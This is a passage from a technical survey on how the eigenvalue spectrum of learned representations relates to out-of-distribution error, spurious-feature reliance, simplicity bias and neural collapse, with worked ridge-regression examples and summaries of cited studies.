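Their example has two directions, μ = 1 and no label noise. Changing the spectrum from (1.8, 0.2) to (1.2, 0.8) raises the effective rank from 1.38 to 1.96. The risk rises from 0.128 to 0.207 for a label that depends on the first direction, and falls from 0.694 to 0.309 for a label that depends on the second.

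Under the same formula, the risk for a label with η = 0.8 falls from 0.241 to a minimum of 0.217 as the effective rank rises to about 1.80, then climbs to 0.25 when the two variances are equal. Two experiments on either side of this minimum would find opposite effects of dimensionality, even with the same label and readout.

Santoso and colleagues prove that, for a given total variance and a given Σθᵢ², equal variances minimise the risk for the least favourable label, so they are the safest choice when nothing is known about the label in advance. This makes precise the argument that a broad spectrum keeps a representation usable for a range of later tasks. The result assumes a fixed penalty μ. With unlimited data, one could reduce μ towards zero, and the excess risk would then vanish for any spectrum with no zero eigenvalues.

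### Adding a distribution shift

The formula extends to a shift in one step, which is a derivation from Santoso and colleagues' result and not part of it. Suppose factor i has sᵢ times as much variance in the new data, while the factors stay uncorrelated and the label depends on them as before. The weights are the same, so the readout still misses the fraction μ/(λᵢ + μ) of factor i's contribution. What it misses now has sᵢ times the variance:

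R_OOD = μ² Σ sᵢθᵢ²/(λᵢ + μ)²

Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, prove a more general formula that reduces to this one with unlimited data. In the two-direction example, quadrupling the variance of the factor that determines the label has these effects:

| Label depends on | Variance of that factor at test time | Error with spectrum (1.8, 0.2) | Error with spectrum (1.2, 0.8) |
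|---|---|---|---|
| First direction | Unchanged | 0.128 | 0.207 |
| First direction | Four times as large | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| Second direction | Unchanged | 0.694 | 0.309 |
| Second direction | Four times as large | 2.78 | 1.23 |

With the spectrum (1.8, 0.2), the error ranges from 0.128 to 2.78, a factor of 22, although every measure of effective dimensionality stays the same. With the more even spectrum (1.2, 0.8), it ranges only from 0.207 to 1.23, so the highest error is lower but the lowest error is higher. The difference between OOD and ID error follows the same pattern because it is three times the ID error in these examples.

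### The effect of limited training data

With limited training examples, the spectrum matters even without an explicit penalty. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression* (Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2021) derives the average OOD error for n training examples. Kernel regression is ridge regression on a fixed, possibly infinite set of features determined by a similarity function between inputs. The eigenvalues λᵢ measure how strongly these features vary over the training distribution.

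A small sample has the same effect as a larger penalty. In the notation used above, the effective penalty κ solves

κ = μ + (κ/n) Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ)

On average, the readout learns a fraction fᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) of the target along direction i. If μ = 0 and there are more directions than examples, the equation implies that these fractions add up to n, the number of examples. Directions with higher variance get a larger share of this total.

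Let eᵢ = (1 − fᵢ)θᵢ be the part of the target that remains unlearned, and σ² the variance of the label noise. Rearranged, Canatar and colleagues' result is

E_OOD = Σᵢⱼ Oᵢⱼeᵢeⱼ + V·(Σ eᵢ² + σ²)

V = (1/n) Σ Oᵢᵢfᵢ² / (1 − (1/n) Σ fᵢ²)

O is the overlap matrix. It contains the average product of each pair of features in the test data, with the features scaled so that the same matrix for the training data is the identity. Its diagonal entries correspond to the sᵢ above, and its other entries measure correlations that appear under the shift. The sum over O is the earlier formula with κ in place of μ. The term with V is the error due to which training sample was drawn. It grows with test variance in the directions that the readout uses, whether or not the label depends on them.

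In this example, two representations each have 100 directions and a total variance of 100, and we fit a linear readout to each using 50 noise-free examples and no penalty. In the first, every direction has variance 1, so the readout learns half the target in each direction, and the expected error is 0.5 for any target of variance 1. In the second, ten directions have variance 9.1 and ninety have 0.1, so the participation ratio is 12 instead of 100. The expected error is 0.0004 for a target that uses only the ten strong directions, but 0.69 for one that uses only the ninety weak ones.

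If the ninety weak factors vary four times as much in the test data, the error with the steep spectrum becomes 0.0008 for the target on the strong directions and 2.3 for the target on the weak ones. With equal variances, the errors are 1.2 and 1.9. The error of 1.2 is more than double its ID value, even though the shift does not change the ten relevant factors, because it amplifies sampling errors in the other ninety.

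Canatar and colleagues also solve a case in which the best dimensionality depends on the amount of data. The training inputs vary equally in M of 120 directions, so their participation ratio is M, while the test inputs vary in all 120. The target depends mostly on 40 directions and very slightly on 20 more. With 30 examples and a negligible penalty, the formula gives an error of about 0.25 for M = 40 and 0.5 for M = 60. With 60 examples, the error is about 0.005 for M = 40 and zero for M = 60. Training on fewer directions speeds up learning, but the readout learns nothing about the directions left out.

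A shift can also reduce the error if it moves test data towards directions that the readout has learned well. Canatar and colleagues demonstrated this with 1,000 images of handwritten 8s and 9s by searching for the weightings of the test images that minimized and maximized the predicted error. The errors of kernel regression and of trained networks with 2,000 units per layer closely matched the predictions. The derivation uses the replica method from statistical physics, which is not fully rigorous, and treats the features as Gaussian. For linear regression, Patil and colleagues proved a formula of the same form without assuming that the inputs are Gaussian or that the labels depend linearly on them.

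### Covariate shift and wider networks

Canatar and colleagues' formula requires the target's coefficient in every direction. In *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021) avoid this by assuming a random target with no preferred direction. They study covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between input and label does not. Their inputs are Gaussian, and the labels are linear in the inputs plus noise. The model is a network with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights stay at their random initial values, so training fits only a ridge readout. The spectrum they use is that of the inputs, not the hidden layer. Their results are exact in the limit where the numbers of input dimensions, hidden units and examples grow in proportion.

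Roughly, one shift is harder than another if it puts relatively more test variance into directions that varied little in training, without lowering the total test variance. If the total variance is the same in training and test data and the label noise is small enough, a harder shift always gives a higher error.

In ordinary linear regression with more examples than dimensions, the simplest case, error is proportional to Σrᵢ/λᵢ, where λᵢ and rᵢ are the training and test variances along the i-th principal direction of the training inputs. Without a shift, this sum is 2 for any two-direction spectrum. If both test variances are 1, it rises to 5.6 for training variances of 1.8 and 0.2, but only to 2.1 for 1.2 and 0.8. For a target with no preferred direction, a broad spectrum therefore protects better against this shift.

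Many shifts have no fixed order of difficulty. Tripuraneni and colleagues constructed two that assign the same four test variances to different directions. The network's width and activation function determined which shift caused the larger error. Ranking two shifts can therefore require knowing the model, even when both covariance matrices are fully known.

The theory also gives a reason why overparameterised networks, which here have more hidden units N than training examples n, are more robust. With no penalty and equal total variance in training and test data, the part of the error that depends on width is proportional to n/(N − n). This factor is 1 when N is twice n and 0.1 when N is eleven times n. It falls because a wider network averages over more random features, so its predictions depend less on which ones it started with. A hard shift multiplies this part of the error by a constant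 greater than 1, so extra width lowers the OOD error by more than the ID error and the gap between them shrinks. The spectrum of the inputs stays the same, so this gain in robustness does not come from higher-dimensional data.

Both errors are a constant plus a multiple of n/(N − n), so plotting one against the other for networks of different widths gives a straight line. This is one possible explanation for the lines that Miller and colleagues found in trained networks. It would also limit what spectral measures can add, because the ID error exactly determines the OOD error among networks in this theory that differ only in width.

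These results are less clear-cut when the total variance changes between training and test data. The readout can then systematically overestimate the target's coefficients, and adding hidden units can increase the error.

### A high-dimensional tail can absorb label noise

In one theory, a participation ratio appears directly in the formula for the error. Mallinar, Zane and colleagues (2024), in *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift*, study linear regression with more input dimensions than examples. Among the many sets of weights that reproduce the noisy training labels exactly, they take the smallest. They divide the input spectrum into k strong directions and a long tail of weak ones, and let R_k be the participation ratio of the tail alone. Under certain conditions on the tail, the error due to label noise is, up to constants,

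α·(k/n) + β·(n/R_k)

A shift multiplies the variances of the strong directions by α and those of the tail by β. Without a shift, both factors equal 1.

If k = 10, n = 100 and a shift raises the variance in the tail fivefold, the expression rises from 0.2 to 0.6 when R_k is 1,000, but only from 0.11 to 0.15 when R_k is 10,000. A tail with many dimensions spreads the fitted noise thinly, so the noise has little effect on any prediction. Such a tail does not protect against a shift in the strong directions, because R_k does not appear in the term with α. The participation ratio of the whole spectrum gives little weight to a weak tail, so it would often not reflect the benefit of a high-dimensional one.

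Mallinar and colleagues tested linear models trained on a two-class version of CIFAR-10. As expected, blurring the test images reduced their variance and improved accuracy, while adding noise increased the variance in the tail of the spectrum and lowered accuracy.

### Retuning the penalty

A fixed penalty exaggerates the effect of the spectrum if one could choose a better penalty for each representation. Patil and colleagues prove that if the target is random and has no preferred direction, the best penalty is the same with and without covariate shift, so one can tune it on data from the training distribution.

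For other targets, the best penalty depends on how the target and the shift align with the spectrum. It can be negative because the limited sample already acts as a penalty, which may be stronger than the new data require. In an experiment on handwritten digits, the best penalty fell from 1.03 without a shift to −0.48 when the test set excluded the digits 2, 3 and 4.

Changing the type of readout does not remove the dependence on alignment either. *Beyond weak convergence of signed spectral measures* (2026) compares ridge regression with other methods that shrink each direction according to its eigenvalue. It proves that ridge can match the best of these methods only if the target's strength is distributed over the nonzero eigenvalues in proportion to the spectrum.

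### Where the linear theory stops

The spectrum alone therefore cannot determine the OOD error. The formulas also require the target's coefficients, which one can estimate from labelled training data, and the overlap matrix, which requires data from the new distribution. A spectral measure taken only on data from the training distribution can work as an early warning if real targets and shifts tend to align with the spectrum in similar ways across networks, which experiments would have to test.

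Most of these results also assume that the label's relation to the features stays fixed, so they do not cover features that correlate with the label only in training. They are about squared error, whereas a classifier's accuracy changes only when a different class gets the highest output.

The theory applies best to linear probes, because a probe is trained on a fixed representation. *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment* (2023) applies the same kind of formula to ridge readouts that predict brain responses from neural network activations. It breaks down the prediction error by eigenvalue and by how well the brain responses align with each eigenvector.

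It is less suitable for a whole network, because training changes the features. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) distinguishes a lazy regime, in which a very wide network's representations hardly change, from a rich regime, in which they adapt to the target. Canatar and colleagues limit their theory to the kernel regime, where the features stay nearly fixed. Santoso and colleagues' theorem varies the eigenvalues while holding the target's coefficients fixed, which is not possible in the rich regime because the spectrum and its alignment with the label develop together.

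Mallinar and colleagues found that three-layer networks responded to shifts much as the linear theory predicts when the inputs had more dimensions than there were training examples, whatever the width of the hidden layers. With fewer input dimensions than examples, even shifts that should have reduced the error increased it, though by less than the harmful ones did. ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images but only 3,072 numbers per image, behaved in the same way. Most image classifiers also have fewer input dimensions than training examples.

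Training can also discard information, which the ridge model rules out by construction. Santoso and colleagues compared two text encoders whose representations, averaged over positions in the text, had nearly identical ranks. They gave each encoder badly corrupted texts and looked for the closest match among a set of clean texts. The match was correct 98.8% of the time for the encoder trained to reproduce the original characters, but only 13.5% of the time for the one trained mainly to give similar representations to clean and corrupted versions of a text.

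## Spurious and nuisance directions

Bombari and Mondelli extend the theory of ridge regression to spurious features, which the formulas above leave out. They calculate how much a readout relies on an image's background when the label depends only on the animal.

### How a penalty creates reliance

Each input in their model has a core part x and a spurious part y, with d numbers in each. The label g is a weighted sum of the numbers in x plus noise. Once x is known, y adds no information about g. But x and y are correlated, so y is also correlated with g.

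Their measure of reliance is the covariance from the boat-and-truck test:

C = Cov(f(x̃, y), g)

where f is the fitted model and x̃ is the core part of an unrelated input. For Gaussian inputs, with n and d both large and in proportion, C is close to

C = θᵀΣ(Σ + τI)⁻¹ P_y Σθ

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the whole input, θ is the vector of true weights (zero for the spurious part), P_y keeps only the spurious coordinates, and τ is the effective penalty, written κ above. The factor θᵀΣ(Σ + τI)⁻¹ is the fitted readout, and Σθ is the vector of each coordinate's covariance with the label. The formula is therefore the sum, over the spurious coordinates, of the readout's weight on each coordinate times that coordinate's covariance with the label.

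With one core variable and one spurious variable, it can be worked out by hand. Let the core variable have variance 1 and equal the label, and let the spurious variable have variance v and correlation ρ with it. The readout then gives the spurious variable a weight of τρ√v/D, where D = (1 + τ)(v + τ) − ρ²v. Its covariance with the label is ρ√v, so

C = ρ²vτ / ((1 + τ)(v + τ) − ρ²v)

The penalty keeps the core weight below 1, which leaves part of the label unexplained. The spurious variable correlates with that part, so putting some weight on it reduces the error. A larger v reduces the penalty for doing so, because a smaller weight has the same effect on the output.

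The table uses ρ = 0.5 and τ = 1. Its last two columns give the squared error when the correlation disappears and when it changes sign.

| Spurious variance v | C | Participation ratio | ID error | Error at ρ = 0 | Error at ρ = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.026 | 1.32 | 0.239 | 0.266 | 0.292 |
| 1 | 0.067 | 1.60 | 0.231 | 0.302 | 0.373 |
| 4 | 0.111 | 1.32 | 0.235 | 0.358 | 0.481 |

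At the same correlation, reliance increases with spurious variance, but the ID error barely reflects the increase. The participation ratio doesn't track it either, because it rises and then falls while C keeps rising. Among networks that differed only in v, higher dimensionality would go with more reliance when the spurious variance was below the core variance, and with less reliance when it was above. For this reason alone, two careful experiments could produce opposite signs for the relationship between dimensionality and reliance.

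C is zero if ρ is zero, however large v is, so a nuisance direction that is uncorrelated with the label gets no weight when data are unlimited. C is also zero if τ is zero. Bombari and Mondelli prove that the expected reliance is zero with no penalty and at least as many examples as input dimensions, because least squares then recovers the true weights plus an error that comes only from label noise, which is unrelated to y. Very strong penalties also remove the reliance, because they shrink the whole output towards zero. With v = 1, C is 0.026 at τ = 0.1, 0.067 at τ = 1 and 0.021 at τ = 10.

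### Separating variance from correlation

With many spurious coordinates, two quantities take over the roles of v and ρ. One is the largest eigenvalue of Σ_yy, the covariance matrix of the spurious part. The other is the smallest eigenvalue of the Schur complement,

S = Σ_yy − Σ_yx Σ_xx⁻¹ Σ_xy

which for Gaussian data is the covariance that remains in y once x is known. In the animal photographs, it describes how much the background still varies among pictures of the same animal. With two variables it is v(1 − ρ²). Bombari and Mondelli prove that C is at most

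τ · s · (λ_max(Σ_yy) − λ_min(S)) / λ_min(S)

where s depends only on the core part and on how strongly the label varies with it. They interpret a large λ_max(Σ_yy) as a sign of a simple feature. Backgrounds look much alike from one picture to the next, so a few directions hold most of their variance.

In their experiment on Gaussian data, reliance rose with λ_max(Σ_yy), as the bound suggests. But they held the Schur complement fixed at 0.5, so the correlation rose along with the variance. In the two-variable formula with τ = 1, raising v from 1 to 4 in this way raises C from 0.14 to 0.54. If the correlation stays fixed instead, C rises only to 0.25, so variance does have an effect, but a smaller one than the experiment suggests.

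Their CIFAR-10 experiment has a similar complication. They fitted linear regression and a wide random network to 10,000 pictures of boats and trucks, treating the central 22 × 22 pixels as the core part and the border as the background. They then whitened the border to various degrees by adding random noise to its pixels, instead of rescaling directions until all their variances were equal, as whitening normally does. Reliance on the border fell as its largest eigenvalue shrank relative to its total variance. But the noise hides the sea and the road as well as flattening the spectrum, so the result is consistent with the theory but doesn't show that the spectrum alone was responsible.

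### The best penalty for familiar data

Practitioners normally choose the penalty that gives the lowest error on held-out ID data. Raising the penalty from zero at first lowers ID error because the model fits less noise. Bombari and Mondelli prove that some reliance remains at the penalty with the lowest ID error if the core coordinates are uncorrelated with equal variance and there are enough examples per input dimension. At that penalty, C is positive and still increases as the penalty grows.

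They observed the same pattern on Color-MNIST, which consists of handwritten zeros, mostly coloured blue, and ones, mostly coloured red. Reliance on colour was close to zero without a penalty and grew as the penalty increased to about 10. The ID error was lowest within that range. Colour helps as long as new zeros are mostly blue, so relying on it is not a failure of the fitting method.

Relying on colour causes error when colour and digit become independent. If the output and the label both have mean 0 and variance 1, the squared error on such data is at least 2 − 2√(1 − C²). This bound is 0.27 for C = 0.5 but 0.01 for C = 0.1, so weak reliance on colour may do little harm under this shift.

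### Why wide networks keep the reliance

Setting the penalty to zero doesn't help a wide network. Bombari and Mondelli trained two-layer networks on Color-MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found substantial reliance even with almost no penalty. To explain this, they analyse a network whose first layer stays random and which has many more hidden units than training examples. They prove that its predictions approach those of ridge regression on the raw inputs, with a penalty that stays positive even if the explicit one is zero:

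λ̃ = (2d/n) · r

The ratio r compares the nonlinear part of the activation function with its linear part. In a very wide random layer, the nonlinear part acts like a small independent disturbance added to each training example, which has the same effect as a ridge penalty. With 800 input dimensions and 2,000 examples, this hidden penalty was roughly 0.05 for tanh and a tenth of that for a nearly linear function. Without an explicit penalty, reliance was clearly positive for tanh and about zero for the nearly linear function.

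The number of hidden units does not appear in λ̃, so adding more does not remove this reliance. In Tripuraneni and colleagues' theory, extra width helps by averaging over random features, which cannot correct a bias that all wide networks share.

### What happens in low-variance directions

Probes should still have a penalty. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) examines linear probes on the internal activations of language models, where many principal directions have very little variance and most presumably have no causal connection with the property being probed. Without a penalty, the weight on each principal direction is its covariance with the target divided by its variance. In a finite sample, even an irrelevant direction has some covariance with the target by chance, and dividing this by a tiny variance produces a large weight.

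With 10,000 examples and a target of variance 1, an irrelevant direction with standard deviation σ has a chance covariance with the target of about σ/100. Its weight is that covariance divided by its variance, or about 1/(100σ), which is 0.01 when σ is 1 and 1 when σ is 0.01. On familiar inputs both directions change the output by about 0.01, so they affect ID accuracy about equally. But a one-unit shift in the representations changes the output by 0.01 if it is along the first direction and by 1 if it is along the second. A ridge penalty prevents such large weights by keeping the divisor away from zero. Bombari and Mondelli avoid the problem by assuming that no direction has a very small variance.

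A penalty makes a model rely less on accidental correlations in low-variance directions and more on real but unstable correlations in high-variance ones. Which effect matters more depends on whether the spurious features lie in low- or high-variance directions.

Whitening the representation tests the second effect fairly directly, since it equalises the variances without removing any information. In the two-variable model, it eliminates the reliance on y at every penalty, because the penalty then shrinks the whole solution by one factor and doesn't move weight from x to y. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) makes a similar argument for max-margin classifiers, which separate the classes by the widest possible gap and also favour high-variance directions. Whitening raised worst-group accuracy on two image benchmarks but made no significant difference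 on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. Variance seems to be part of why probes use spurious features, at least for images.

### Simplicity bias in trained networks

A network that learns its own features has no comparable formula, but researchers have long observed a similar tendency, called simplicity bias. Networks often rely on the simplest features that fit the training data and ignore others that would be more robust. Even linear classifiers do this on easy tasks where the core feature would suffice. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) traced this to the geometric and statistical skews that a spurious correlation creates in the training data.

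"Simple" is hard to define for real images. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, define the bias by the number of input directions that a model uses. A model has it if two conditions hold:

- Its output depends almost entirely on the input's projection onto a few directions.
- A second model, trained on the input with those directions removed, is still accurate.

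Without the second condition, the definition would also cover a model that ignores directions because they are useless.

They prove that the bias can be extreme. In their theorem, one coordinate separates two classes with a straight boundary, and any number of other coordinates separate them only with a curved one. If training converges, an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, trained in the rich regime, uses only the first coordinate.

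The experiments used small networks trained on the frozen 2,048-dimensional representations of a ResNet-50. These networks were tested on spliced representations, which combined the important directions from one picture with all the other directions from a second. On Waterbirds, three directions from the first picture were enough to predict its label with 91.5% accuracy, compared with 91.9% for intact representations. On Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, ten directions gave 75.9%, compared with 79.5%.

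The number of directions in which a representation varies can thus differ greatly from the number a readout uses. Retraining without the important directions also changed which pictures the network misclassified. On Waterbirds, two networks trained in the ordinary way shared 97% of their mistakes, as a percentage of the mistakes of whichever network made fewer, while the original and retrained networks shared 85%. Averaging the outputs of the original and retrained networks improved resistance to random noise in the representations.

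The three directions could encode the bird, the background or a mixture of the two, so these results do not show that they were spurious. The accuracy figures are also averages over all pictures, not worst-group accuracies. The spectrum of the readout's weights does not reliably indicate the bias either. In networks trained in the lazy regime, six directions determined almost all predictions on Waterbirds even though the effective rank of the first-layer weights stayed high.

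### Finding spurious features among principal components

A person has to look at images to learn what a direction encodes. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) did this for all 1,000 ImageNet classes in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, using a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial perturbations. For each class, they multiplied every penultimate-layer activation by its readout weight for that class, so the products sum to the class score apart from a constant. They then computed the principal components of these products over the class's training images. Each component's contribution to the score can be calculated separately.

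For each class, they took the 128 components with the most variance and, starting from a plain grey image, generated a picture that maximised each component's contribution. A human labeller then reviewed the ten components whose pictures the network assigned to the class most confidently, together with the training images that activated them most. The labeller marked a component as spurious if the pictures consistently showed an object other than the class. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious components remained, in 233 classes.

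The second component for "hummingbird" corresponds to a bird feeder, which is visible in about 15% of the training images for that class. Neuhaus and colleagues collected photographs of feeders without hummingbirds, and four ImageNet models labelled them "hummingbird". The models gave the same label to some pictures of bees on a feeder, even though "bee" is an ImageNet class.

High-variance components are evidently a good place to look for spurious features. In the two-variable example with v = 4, the first principal direction is about 92% spurious, measured by squared length, which may explain why the search can work. But only about 3% of the 10,000 components shown to the labeller were spurious, so high variance is weak evidence that any particular component is spurious. The search also left out the other 1,920 components of each class, so it can't be used to estimate how common spurious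 features are among them. And it depends on variation within a class, so it would probably have missed the feeder if every training image of a hummingbird had included one.

This kind of analysis suits some datasets better than others. *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (2025) used two-dimensional maps of learned representations and found spurious features fairly separate from other features in two image benchmarks, Waterbirds and MetaShift. They were more entangled in CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. Such maps distort distances, but the paper's editing method also worked less well on CelebA, which is consistent with this difference.

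### Nuisance features and memorised labels

Nuisance features that are uncorrelated with the label can also do harm if a network uses them to memorise wrong labels. In 2024, Sanyal and colleagues separated the effect of wrong labels from the effect of memorising them, using more than 400 networks in the satellite-image experiment mentioned earlier. ID and OOD accuracy were positively correlated when the training labels were correct. The correlation was weaker but still positive when many labels were wrong and training stopped before the networks had memorised them. It was negative only among networks that had fitted every wrong label. On coloured digits, the correlation was similarly positive at low label noise and negative at high noise.

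For linear classifiers, they prove a lower bound on the damage. Consider an input that the classifier assigns correctly to the positive class, and a shift that moves only the nuisance features. The probability that the shift changes the prediction is at least 1 − e^(−Γ), with

Γ = k(w_min γ − m/k)² / (2σ²w_max²)

Here k is the number of nuisance features the classifier uses, and w_min and w_max are the smallest and largest sizes of their weights. γ is the average distance by which the shift moves these features against the weights, σ is the spread of the shift, and m is the largest score the classifier gives any input. The bound applies once k is at least m/(w_min γ). With all weights at 0.1 and γ, σ and m equal to 1, the bound is 0 for 10 nuisance features, 92% for 20 and almost 100% for 50.

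This is compatible with Mallinar and colleagues' finding that a tail with many dimensions makes fitted noise harmless, because the two results concern different shifts. If a fixed total squared weight W² is spread evenly over k features, each has a weight of W/√k. When a shift moves the features independently by about σ each, its effects mostly cancel, and the output changes by about σW whatever k is. When a shift moves every feature by σ against the sign of its weight, the effects add up to σW√k, so additional dimensions make the shift more harmful.

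Shifts seem to resemble the second case only when they have a systematic cause, such as an adversary or a spurious correlation that reverses. Sanyal and colleagues argue that a shift is very unlikely to be exactly orthogonal to the weights. But in their simulation, with one core feature and 299 nuisance features, ID and OOD accuracy were clearly negatively related only when the shift lay within about 45 degrees of the most harmful direction. A random direction in a space that large is usually within a few degrees of orthogonal to it.

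When a fifth of the labels in the same simulation were wrong, more data raised ID accuracy, but the classifier used more nuisance features and OOD accuracy fell. With correct labels, more data did not lower OOD accuracy.

In 2025, Salaudeen and colleagues searched standard datasets, without adding any wrong labels, for subsets where higher ID accuracy goes with lower OOD accuracy. The largest such subset in each dataset held about half of the test comments in a dataset on toxic language, 40% of the tissue images from one hospital, and only 6% of a collection of sketches. The results show that the reversal also occurs in data that has not been artificially corrupted, and that its extent varies greatly between datasets. They don't rule out memorisation as an explanation, because the datasets may contain natural labelling errors.

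### Same spectrum, different reliance

Rotating a representation leaves its spectrum unchanged, which is the strongest reason to doubt that a spectrum could reveal spurious reliance. For example, three networks might distinguish cows from camels using two coordinates, one for the animal's shape and one for the background. In training, cows always stand on grass and camels on sand. Each coordinate has a variance of 1 within each class, and the class means lie on opposite sides of the origin, each 2 units away. The networks differ only in the direction that separates the means.

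| Network separates the classes by | Pooled eigenvalues | Within-class eigenvalues | ID accuracy | Accuracy with backgrounds swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 5, 1 | 1, 1 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Shape and background equally | 5, 1 | 1, 1 | 97.7% | 50% |
| Background | 5, 1 | 1, 1 | 97.7% | 2.3% |

The three networks have the same ID accuracy and the same effective dimensionality by every formula, pooled or per class. Measures that use class labels, such as NC1 and the GLUE measures, are also the same for all three, because rotation doesn't affect them either. Changing the readout penalty would not change the accuracies, because the best readout points along the first principal direction in each network.

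The readout's alignment with the core and spurious features decides the outcome. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) proves this for linear classifiers on similar Gaussian data. The worst-group error depends on how much the readout's output changes with each feature, relative to the output's spread. The worst groups are typically the combinations missing from training, such as cows on sand.

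A spectral measure could still be useful if networks that rely on backgrounds tended to have a characteristic spectrum. This link would depend on the training method and dataset, and could fail when either changed. Testing for it requires shifts that break the spurious correlation. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* recommends looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that disrupt old correlations.

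### Data that can tell the directions apart

Class labels show which directions predict the label in training, but not which will continue to do so. In the cow and camel example, more pictures of the same kind would not help, because shape and background always agree. The training set needs exceptions, such as a cow on sand, and the Schur complement measures how informative they are. In unpenalised regression with one core and one spurious variable, the Schur complement is v(1 − ρ²), where v is the variance of the spurious variable and ρ is its correlation with the core variable. With n examples, the variance of the estimated spurious weight is proportional to 1/(n·v(1 − ρ²)), so raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.99 requires about 38 times as many examples for the same precision. This calculation assumes that the label depends on the core variable alone.

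Labels for the background make its direction much easier to find. One can subtract the average representation of cows on sand from that of cows on grass. The class is the same in both, so the difference points along the background direction, provided nothing else differs between the two sets of pictures.

Reweighting groups of training data may not remove spurious correlations if the group labels are too coarse. In an example adapted from Zhou and colleagues, the training data consists of two groups of animal pictures. In the first, every picture on sand shows a camel, and pictures on grass are evenly split between camels and cows. In the second, every picture on grass shows a cow, and pictures on sand are evenly split. Giving the second group more weight weakens the link between sand and camels but strengthens the one between grass and cows, so no weighting removes both. Reweighting could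 easily remove both if each combination of animal and background had its own group.

Paired data replace background labels with controlled changes. In *Invariant Features in Language Models*, Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026) start from a text and produce two sets of variants, paraphrases that keep its meaning and alterations that change it. They record how each variant moves the representation of the text's last token, and compute a matrix of average squared movements for each set, S_keep and S_change. The directions they look for solve

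S_change v = λ S_keep v

For each solution v, λ is the average squared movement along v when the meaning changes, divided by the average squared movement under paraphrasing. A direction where this average is 4 when the meaning changes and 0.1 under paraphrasing has λ = 40, and they treat it as carrying meaning. A direction where it is 4 in both cases has λ = 1 and is closer to a nuisance direction. Because there are far fewer paraphrases than dimensions, S_keep is zero along most directions, so they add a small constant to its diagonal to keep λ finite.

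The ordinary spectrum would give those two directions similar importance if they varied equally over the whole dataset. The paired comparison separates them, but only for the changes that someone thought to make. Paraphrases, for example, change the wording of a text and keep its topic, so they cannot expose a readout that wrongly relies on the topic. The comparison also identifies nuisance directions in general, and finding out which of them are spurious requires training labels as well.

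## Loss of dimensions in the later layers

Training on class labels tends to remove information that distinguishes members of the same class, such as a cow's breed, mostly in the later layers. This leaves in-distribution accuracy intact but can make the representation much less useful for new classes.

### Why class labels shrink classes

Classifiers usually learn by minimising cross-entropy, a loss that falls as the network gives more probability to the correct class. With two classes, the loss for one picture is ln(1 + e^(−m)), where the margin m is the score of the correct class minus the score of the other. If two pictures of cows have margins of 1 and 7, the network classifies both correctly and their average loss is 0.157. If both margins were 4, the average margin would be the same but the average loss would fall to 0.018. The network can therefore lower its loss by representing pictures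 of the same class more similarly, even when accuracy is already 100%.

This argument applies only to variation that changes the scores. Variation in other directions, perhaps including the cow's breed, does not affect the loss, so minimizing the loss does not require preserving it. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, gradually shrinks any weights that serve only to carry such variation forward.

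In-distribution accuracy stays high despite this loss because it depends only on which class gets the highest score, but a new task may need the lost variation. If every cow has the same representation, no readout can separate Holsteins from Herefords, however many labelled examples it gets. If the breeds' representations still differ very slightly, a penalised readout makes little use of the difference.

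### Neural collapse

Researchers call the extreme case neural collapse. Papyan, Han and Donoho described it in 2020 in networks trained further after reaching 100% training accuracy. The within-class covariance C_within shrinks relative to the between-class covariance C_between, so the ratio NC1 approaches zero.

The class means also settle into a regular arrangement, as Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2025) explain in *Unpacking Softmax*. The vectors from the overall mean to the class means have equal lengths, and the cosine of the angle between any two is −1/(P − 1) for P classes. Three means form an equilateral triangle, which needs two dimensions, and P means need P − 1. The readout's weights for each class point towards that class's mean, and the network assigns each input to the class with the nearest mean.

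When a network has fully collapsed on P classes of equal size, the participation ratio, effective rank and numerical rank all equal P − 1, which is 9 for CIFAR-10. Any two networks that have fully collapsed on CIFAR-10 therefore have the same effective dimensionality, even if they perform very differently on new data.

Networks often do not collapse fully. Data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images, can keep training accuracy below 100%, and none of the networks in *Unpacking Softmax* met all the conditions for collapse at once. Collapse is also a property of the training classes, so images of animals outside those classes can still spread out in the same representation.

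### The tunnel effect

Classes begin to shrink well before the last layer. In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) traced this shrinkage through fully connected networks, VGGs and ResNets. They trained these image networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the larger, ten-class CINIC-10, then fitted a linear probe to every layer.

The extractor runs from the input to the first layer whose probe reaches 95% of the network's final in-distribution accuracy, or 98% in some analyses. The remaining layers are called the tunnel. In VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10, the extractor ended at layer 7 of 19 with either threshold. In ResNet-34, it ended at layer 20 with the 95% threshold and layer 29 with the 98% one, so the boundary isn't always sharp.

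The later layers of VGG-19 barely improved how well a linear readout could separate the ten classes, but they reduced the variance within classes and moved the class means apart. The numerical rank, the count of covariance eigenvalues above a thousandth of the largest, dropped to about the number of classes.

Both changes can lower this measure. Suppose the largest eigenvalue is 10 and comes from the differences between classes, while a direction within the classes has a variance of 0.02, which is above the threshold of 0.01 and therefore counts. If the class means move apart until the largest eigenvalue is 100, the threshold rises to 0.1 and the direction no longer counts, although its variance hasn't changed. A fall in numerical rank therefore does not directly measure how much variation the network has discarded.

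The rank of the deeper layers collapsed within the first 75 training steps and stayed low. This is related to neural collapse but is a different process, because neural collapse develops after the network has fitted its training data.

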